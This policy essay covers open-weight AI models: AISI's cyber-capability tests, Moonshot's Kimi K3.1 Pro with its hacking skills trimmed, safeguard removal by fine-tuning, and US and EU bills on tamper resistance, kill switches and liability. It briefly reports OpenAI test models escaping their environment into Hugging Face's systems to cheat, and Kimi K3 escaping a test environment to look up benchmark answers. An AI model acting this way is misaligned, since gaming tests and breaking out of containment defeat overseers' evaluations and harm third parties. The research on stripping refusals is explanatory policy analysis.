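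Copying and danger are separate complaints. If the government had stopped all distillation, Chinese models would have improved more slowly, but their safeguards would have been no better. Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

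### Four to seven months behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had just published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. This gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable one.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest would normally need someone with over ten years' experience in security. In the second, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for a closed model that had done about as well as an open one and counted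 the months between their releases.

The best open-weight model in the tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open-weight models in general. AISI also tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer network tests. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort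 to get the best performance from them.

A model's price may matter to attackers as much as its capability. One long run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably get less far.

The closed models in these comparisons dated from before April 2026, when two new ones, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. K3 was the first chance to see whether open-weight models were keeping up. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it while its weights were still private. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment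 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

So in July Kimi K3, the model that had alarmed Washington, was well behind at hacking, regardless of its general rankings, but the gap was closing quickly. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found it much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. Irregular also noted that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on one hard benchmark.

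### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The open letter that Nvidia published on 24 July had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models only days before it signed.

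Much of the letter is about business. The signatories wanted customers to be able to choose a cheap model for an easy job, keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

On security, they admitted that nobody can easily trace or undo modified versions of a published model. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also said that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed when one of them failed.

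An attack on Hugging Face that same month had provided a good example. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models with their safeguards turned off, and the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their guardrails interfered with the analysis because it involved sending them real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Vetted access to a closed model without those guardrails might also have solved the problem, but Hugging Face would have needed to arrange it before the attack.

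The signatories' comparison of open weights with open-source software was weaker, because nobody can read and correct weights as a programmer does source code. Researchers still learn a lot by experimenting on published models. Thinking Machines credits such work with showing that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that changing a single direction in a model's internal signals can remove refusals. Developers needed these findings, but people who strip refusals from models needed them too.

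Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition, he wrote, but would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States had, a danger he thought was the same whether or not anyone published the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

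Amodei also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was likely in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a vaccine programme takes years even when it goes well. He thought testing should settle such questions. Testers can find out whether a model knows how to make a virus more dangerous, but a laboratory test can't show whether hospitals and vaccine makers would keep up.

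The same test would also restrict open-weight models more, because the developer of a closed model found to be dangerous could add filters and monitoring and still sell it. An open-weight developer could not, so for the most capable models a testing requirement could work much like a ban on publication until filtering improves. That may well be right for a model that could help start a pandemic, but it explains why Anthropic's critics were not reassured.

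In a headline about open-weight models, Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and had paid a large settlement over its library of pirated books. He argued that distillation, like training on books, is a way of learning from what others have produced. He also thought restrictions would give China the next generation of software, because developers would keep building on open models, as they once built on Linux, and those models would be Chinese. Amodei agreed with him about a ban, but not about distillation or how much to trust a company that sells closed models. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, shared Masnick's distrust. But supporters of open weights had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Microsoft rents them computers.

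### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines, which publishes models itself, proposed treating openness as a series of steps. A developer would begin by letting a limited group use the model over the internet under supervision. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access next, and the developer would release the weights last, if at all. At each step the developer should "choose the most open option the evidence supports".

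Releasing a model in stages gives defenders a head start, as when Anthropic let a small group of organisations use Mythos Preview first. It also lets a developer change its mind at any point before it publishes the weights. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe enough in a year, once people have fixed the software it could attack. Thinking Machines sells one of the intermediate stages, a fine-tuning service called Tinker, but the argument for staged release doesn't depend on that.

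The company admits it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. Competition makes this harder. If AISI's estimate is right, a developer that held back even the world's best model for seven months could expect someone else to publish one as good at hacking in the meantime. Moonshot's own supervised stage for K3 lasted eleven days, which was enough for the British and American institutes to run some tests but far too little for anyone to act on the results.

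### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this time it removed some of the model's hacking ability first. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

No American law required Moonshot to cut its model's hacking skills, but the company had other reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot also wants foreign businesses to build on its models, and looking reckless could deter them. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the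 week before the release, but Moonshot must have decided what to leave out of the training data before then.

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as this training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

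Moonshot also trained a comparable version without the removal and published both results, which developers rarely do. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
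| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal took back 9.5 of them:

9.5 / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

That is a little unfair to Moonshot, because scores near 100% cannot differ by much. The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%. Even so, it solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

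The biology filters in *Deep Ignorance* had reduced models to the level of guessing. One likely reason for the difference is that virology depends on precise facts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested, while hacking depends much more on general skill. To attack a large program, a model mostly needs to be able to read it, understand how it manages memory and try one idea after another, and Moonshot deliberately kept those abilities.

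The timing of the filtering may also have mattered. Moonshot seems to have started with K3, which had already learned whatever its original training text contained about security, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the filtered text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a model of this size from scratch on filtered data. If general skill is the main reason, filtering will become less effective against hacking as models improve. A law requiring developers to remove cyberattack material would then be easy to obey, and K3.1 Pro would presumably have complied with it.

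Moonshot defends the result by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people who maintain old software that few experts check. But the companies behind those closed models can monitor for misuse. Moonshot's standard of comparison also loosens with every new release, like the one Thinking Machines used for Inkling.

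Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No one seems to have published a test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. Outsiders could try to restore it by training the model on public collections of software flaws and attack code, but they couldn't tell how close they had come to 90.5% unless Moonshot shared its in-house test.

AISI tested K3.1 Pro's remaining capabilities and reported in December that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level and concludes that the gap has broadly held. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that the testers used the model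 as Moonshot served it, that it refused nothing, and that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker who can get that performance without changing any weights has little reason to restore the capabilities that were removed. By Moonshot's own figures, the attacker could also download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Rules that stop at the border

In June the American government cut off all foreigners' access to Mythos 5. Five months later anyone could download a Moonshot model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. No American official had any say in what Moonshot removed from the model before releasing it.

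Congress can regulate American developers, and it could also order American websites to take down foreign models and forbid American businesses to use them. But most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and users outside the United States could still get them. A safeguard rule for American publishers alone would not cover the models that attackers are most likely to choose. If the rule made American models worse or delayed their release, it would also send ordinary customers to Chinese ones.

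The size of the largest models gives the United States some leverage. Even if each weight takes up only half a byte, K3 needs

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most people who want to run it will have to rent machines, and by one estimate that Hedlin cites, the United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity. A rule for companies that rent out computers might therefore reach users of foreign models whom a rule for publishers would miss. Those companies don't usually inspect what their customers run, however, and making them do so would raise many of the objections that people have to scanning private messages. Smaller models are also improving, and they need much less memory.

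China could bind Moonshot directly. Its draft controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. It isn't obvious that either rule would cover a general model like K3.1 Pro. Uren expects Beijing to become less comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove, but until now Beijing has gained influence from the world building on Chinese models. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would be a victim too.

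Hedlin argues that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position if it had leading open-weight models of its own. Without them, China could see any proposal for joint rules as an attempt to cripple its industry. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. This could put better safeguards in the model that most people download, though a determined attacker could still use a less careful company's model. The Clinton administration also tried to create a market for its preferred technology when the Justice Department bought 9,000 Clipper phones, but hardly anyone else wanted one. Good open-weight models are already in demand among companies.

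## Laws and bills on safeguards in published models

Neither California's AI safety law nor the European Union's AI Act requires tamper resistance by name. Nor does the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. A European code of practice that companies can choose to sign comes closest to requiring it.

Some bills instead require a result, such as safeguards that prevent mass casualties, and leave the method to the developer. Others require a process, usually writing, publishing and following a safety plan. Several would make developers pass a test or get approval before release, and a few would make them pay for harm afterwards. How much these bills would affect a company that publishes weights depends largely on whether its duties extend to versions that other people have modified.

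### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California's legislature came closest to requiring a result. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

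Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining, among other things, how its tests dealt with later modifications. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to take "reasonable care" to add safeguards that kept the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

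A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy combined with other software, or a fine-tuned copy. Open-source developers objected that a publisher would be responsible for strangers' work. In June 2024 Wiener amended the bill so that the original developer's responsibility ended once someone else had retrained the model with at least a quarter of the computing used to train the original. By the end of August the limit was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Anyone who exceeded it would become the developer of a new model and take on all of a developer's duties. Below the limit, the original developer would still have to take reasonable care over the result, while the person who retrained the model would have no duties.

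These amendments protected small companies that adapt other people's models. They did little for publishers, because removing safeguards costs far less than the $10 million limit. The further training that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models cost about $100. Even if a similar attack on a leading model cost a thousand times as much, that would be $100,000, or 1% of the limit.

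It is hard to know what reasonable care would have required under SB 1047. Courts usually ask what a sensible company would have done, given the risk and the cost of reducing it. In 2024 nobody had a safeguard that survived determined fine-tuning, so if someone removed a model's refusals, a court might have excused the developer because no better method existed, or it might have decided that a sensible company would have kept the weights private. As the bill's supporters pointed out, developers already faced the same uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. But negligence law applies after an injury, and SB 1047 would have made a publisher settle the question before a release it could not reverse.

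The shutdown duty caused more alarm than it deserved, because by August 2024 it applied only to copies that the developer controlled. A published copy on someone else's computer could have kept running. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that month that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control made it possible to obey but useless against the copies most likely to lack safeguards.

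Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His reasons did not depend on whether a developer published the weights, so the veto did not resolve how the law should treat derivative models.

### From safeguards to disclosure

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It sets procedural requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, who must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

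Under SB 53, a large developer could write in its framework that it expects users to remove a published model's refusals and considers the remaining risk acceptable. It would probably comply if that honestly described its assessment and it did everything else the framework promised. But a developer that promises to test its models against fine-tuning must do so, and one that describes refusals as a lasting protection for published weights might break the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's duty of care over derivatives.

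The same thing happened elsewhere in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. These laws are easier to comply with because companies don't have to invent anything, but they are unlikely to make a developer that ignores tampering start considering it.

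California has one law meant to keep a feature in a model after other people modify it, though the feature is unrelated to weapons. The state's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in their output. As signed, the Act required a provider to make its licensees preserve the marking function, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it. Open-source licences are normally permanent, so a publisher of weights would have had trouble complying, and revoking a licence would not have deleted anyone's copy.

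In Congress, Don Beyer's disclosure bill of March 2026 was milder and would exempt fully open-source models, according to Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The exemption may be narrower than it sounds, because most companies that publish weights keep their training data private, so the regulator might not consider their models fully open.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

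The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on its model. It is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

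A model with "systemic risk" loses this exemption. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks of releasing it, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights or is based outside Europe, as long as it offers the model in Europe.

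The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to using safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. The measures must also take account of how the company releases the model. The code suggests filtering the training data as one method.

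Read strictly, this would rule out publishing a dangerous model protected only by refusals, because a developer that releases the weights knows that attackers can fine-tune them for as long as they like, and its safeguards have to withstand that. But the code doesn't specify how many training steps or what attacker budget the safeguards must withstand, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge those criteria, but until it does, each developer largely decides what "sufficiently" means.

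The code also requires signatories to protect their weights from theft, but it exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. The American export rule of January 2025 had a similar exemption.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* stresses that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines are binding. Signing gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show this by other means. OpenAI signed, but Meta, then the best-known American publisher of model weights, refused in 2025.

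The guidelines also deal with modified versions. Someone who changes a model becomes responsible as the provider of the new version if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so the attacker could have gone on for

(1/3) ÷ (1/1,800) = 600

times as long before reaching that limit. A company that substantially rebuilds a model takes on duties of its own, but someone who strips its safeguards almost never will. The original developer still has to assess the risks of putting the model on the market, which should include the risk that people will do exactly this.

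Only the Commission enforces these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That order would come too late for an open-weight model, so the threat of a fine has to make developers comply before release.

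### The bills in Congress

The number of US federal AI bills grew in 2026. On 4 June a bipartisan House group released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its safety rules were much like those the states already had. Among these rules, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a published framework covering risk thresholds, the security of weights and decisions about release. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care would again raise the question, raised earlier by SB 1047, of whether a company's responsibility for a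 model extends to what others turn it into.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that had most of the attention by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the earlier federal drafts, none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a July bill on shutting models down.

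| Bill | Main demand on developers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish and follow a risk framework; the largest must hire licensed verifiers | Process |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Undergo independent verification, without binding federal safety standards | Process |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Testing before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet government standards, with government evaluators inside the company; pay for some harms | Testing before release, and liability |
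| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Result |

The accounts of the December bills mention no requirement that safeguards survive fine-tuning. A regulator could still add one under the SAFE AI Act, because the government would set the safety standards later.

### How the FRONTIER Act treats published weights

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan, who later led the revision. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each release and report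 safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier.

The bill defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify. It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. A company that first sold access to a model and later released the weights would therefore have to publish a second report, with any new assessment of catastrophic risk, by the day it released them. This requirement would have applied to Kimi K3 if the law had covered Moonshot.

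Verifiers assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't tell them to fine-tune the model, but they could hardly make this assessment without considering fine-tuning. Deployment includes making a model available for modification, so a death caused with an altered copy can count as a result of the original release. A good verifier would ask for tampering tests, and the regulator could make them a minimum requirement. A verifier could still test the model only with its refusals intact and write a plausible report, but the regulator could revoke its licence for doing so.

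The bill handles comparisons with other models better than Thinking Machines and Moonshot did. Information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it from a source other than another general AI model, so a developer could point to a library book but not to a rival's weights. The drafting isn't quite consistent, because another clause covers weapons assistance that is "not publicly available" but leaves unclear whether help from a downloadable model counts as public.

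Developers must report "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights within 72 hours of learning of it. The drafters presumably meant modification by intruders, but if a licence forbids users to remove safeguards, the developer would arguably have to report every copy it learns has had them removed. Developers could avoid this reporting by choosing a licence that permits any modification, an incentive Congress would not want to create.

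The bill also leaves unclear when someone who fine-tunes a published model becomes a developer. A model's computing total includes the original training and any later changes, so a student who makes a small change to a very large model has a model above the threshold. The more natural reading is that a developer must have used that much computing itself. The regulator should settle this, since a violation of the reporting rules can cost $1 million a day.

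The regulator may raise the thresholds for computing and money but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the bill, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Orders that follow the copies but not their owners

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew an order by making a new finding each time. The order could depend on whether the model has specified safeguards, so the government could allow a version with those safeguards and stop one without them.

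An order would apply automatically to versions that anyone made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This is the broadest treatment of derivatives in any of the texts. But under a separate clause, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them.

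Suppose a company publishes a model in March and the Secretary issues an order in June. The company and its affiliates have to stop distributing the model. A website that hosts the files under an agreement with the company, and has seen the order, would be unwise to keep hosting them. A hobbyist who downloaded the weights in April and has no connection with the company seems free to keep using them and to post a version with the safeguards removed. The order covers that version, but no one bound by the order controls it.

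Congress could bind everyone who has a copy, but it would need a way to find them. A general ban on possessing or sharing a file would also face stronger First Amendment objections than regulation of a company's product. The bill's narrower scope is therefore probably sensible, but its penalties, up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison for wilful violations, fall on the people best able to prevent publication, who are also the least able to undo it.

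The bill would also have made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not have used export law against Claude Fable 5 on that ground. The sponsors also wanted uniform rules across the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill would displace. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

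### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval, based on work by independent verifiers, before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, intervening before release is much better than issuing any emergency order afterward, because a refusal prevents the first copy. Approving open weights is also a bigger decision because nobody can reverse it later, so a cautious official will probably demand more evidence or refuse.

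That evidence has to be about the model people will have after release. Testing a model as its developer serves it, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would not be enough for a licence to publish. Testers would also have to fine-tune the weights and look for abilities the developer had suppressed.

The SAFE AI Act draft would go further by putting government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Jacobs said in the outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara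 Jacobs, 2026), that no industry "gets to police itself" and promised civil penalties and emergency powers.

Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The delay is a particular problem for open-weight models. If they stay four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, one that hacks as well as today's best will be available for download about a year before the standards apply.

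Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would create a framework for testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The government already reviews some models, though no law requires it. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Soon afterwards, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, first released it to a small group of trusted partners and disclosed their participation to officials. The administration cleared the model for general release in July. The group sees this as informal government approval, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect make the practice official.

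The voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, perhaps as a concession to their publishers or because the most capable ones come from Chinese companies that answer to another government. The exclusion is backwards for safety, because open-weight models are the ones that officials most need to review before release. American testers did examine Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, so an informal review of an open model is possible if the developer agrees.

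### A switch for software that others run

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $2 million a day for lacking the ability to shut a model down and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

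This would have been a reasonable response to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI was running the models on its own systems, but it does not suit a model that thousands of other people run. A developer could build a switch into the accompanying software, for example by requiring approval from a central server each time the model starts, but anyone with the weights could run them with other software. If the duty covers every copy, it is a ban on publishing the weights of any model the bill applies to. If it covers only the copies that the developer controls, as SB 1047 did after its amendments, publishers can easily comply without affecting the public copies.

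The bill leaves CISA to decide which companies, models and incidents the rules cover, so CISA would have a large part in choosing between these outcomes. Congress should make that choice itself. Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act has faults, but it at least allows for the possibility that the required technology doesn't exist, by asking for best endeavours.

### Liability for what others do with a model

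Lawmakers can make developers liable for harm instead of defining what counts as a good safeguard. Developers then have a reason to find out how easily their safeguards can be removed, and regulators don't have to specify how large an attacker's budget a safeguard must withstand.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, has drafted a model state bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their frontier models, even if they had been careful and the model had no defect. All the frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to divide it according to their contributions. According to the bill's summary, open-weight releases "carry responsibility".

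A publisher has good reason to fear joint liability. If a stranger removes a model's safeguards and someone uses the model in an attack, the stranger may be anonymous or penniless, leaving the publisher as the only one worth suing. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat frontier models as products. A product's maker can usually escape liability if someone else substantially altered the product, but under this bill at least some of the changes that a release makes possible would not count as substantial alteration. The bill does exempt people whose contribution was too remote from the harm for a reasonable jury to blame them.

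There is a fair argument for this. Publishers know that people will remove the refusals, much as a manufacturer knows that users will take an inconvenient guard off a machine, and they get the commercial benefits of wide distribution. But liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage:

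expected harm: $10,000,000,000 / 1,000 = $10 million

expected cost to a company worth $500 million: $500,000,000 / 1,000 = $500,000

The company would have a financial reason to spend up to $500,000 on preventing the disaster, a twentieth of what would be worthwhile for society. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, if an insurer were willing to set a price. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States would have even less to fear from an American court judgment.

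Critics of the SAFE AI Act draft say that it would make publishers liable for fine-tuned versions of their models. This is plausible for autonomous models but too broad as a description of the draft. Hashim and colleagues describe its liability rule as covering unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. The rule doesn't fit the usual fear about open weights, that someone removes a model's safeguards and asks it how to make a weapon, because that person intends the harm and carries it out. It fits better when a business fine-tunes a published model to work on its own and the model then breaks into a stranger's computer. Even then, the publisher would be liable only if the fine-tuned copy still counts as its model. If the business counts as the developer of a new model, the business is liable instead.

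### The safe-harbour alternative

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some lawsuits if it has taken specified precautions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers without it would have faced the ordinary risk of being sued.

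A legislature could protect publishers of open-weight models from liability if they take precautions that already exist. A publisher might have to filter specified biological material from its training data, let outsiders try to restore the missing knowledge on several different budgets, and publish the results. In return, it would not be liable if someone else modified the model and misused it, and whoever fine-tuned the model would be responsible for the new version. This would reward careful developers without banning anyone from publishing, and small developers would know in advance what they had to do.

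A developer could complete every step, get alarming test results, and still publish with legal protection. To prevent this, the legislature would have to withhold protection from models that did badly, which brings back the problem of setting a pass mark. Victims might also be left with nobody to sue except the person who altered the model. A fixed list of precautions also goes out of date. A list written in 2024 might well have included TAR, which other researchers had defeated before the end of that year.

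The July FRONTIER Act also contains a safe harbour, but for licensed verifiers, who would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed unless their wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few organisations would risk certifying anything. A verifier that carelessly approved an open-weight model could still lose its licence and reputation, but the bill would not give the same immunity to the developer that relied on it.

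## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The five encryption cases and three AI cases compare as follows.

| Case | Could anyone build it? | What did it cost in security? | Who got round it? | What became of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, but users could disable the access | Little, because few people used it | Blaze, and buyers who chose other products | The government gave up |
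| Export limits on encryption | Yes, as deliberately weak versions | Leftover weak ciphers exposed web users in 2015 | PGP's users and foreign software makers | The government lifted most limits in 2000 |
| Wiretap access in phone networks | Yes, in the phone companies' own switches | Spies tapped Greek ministers; Salt Typhoon stole surveillance-related data | People who use end-to-end encryption | Still law |
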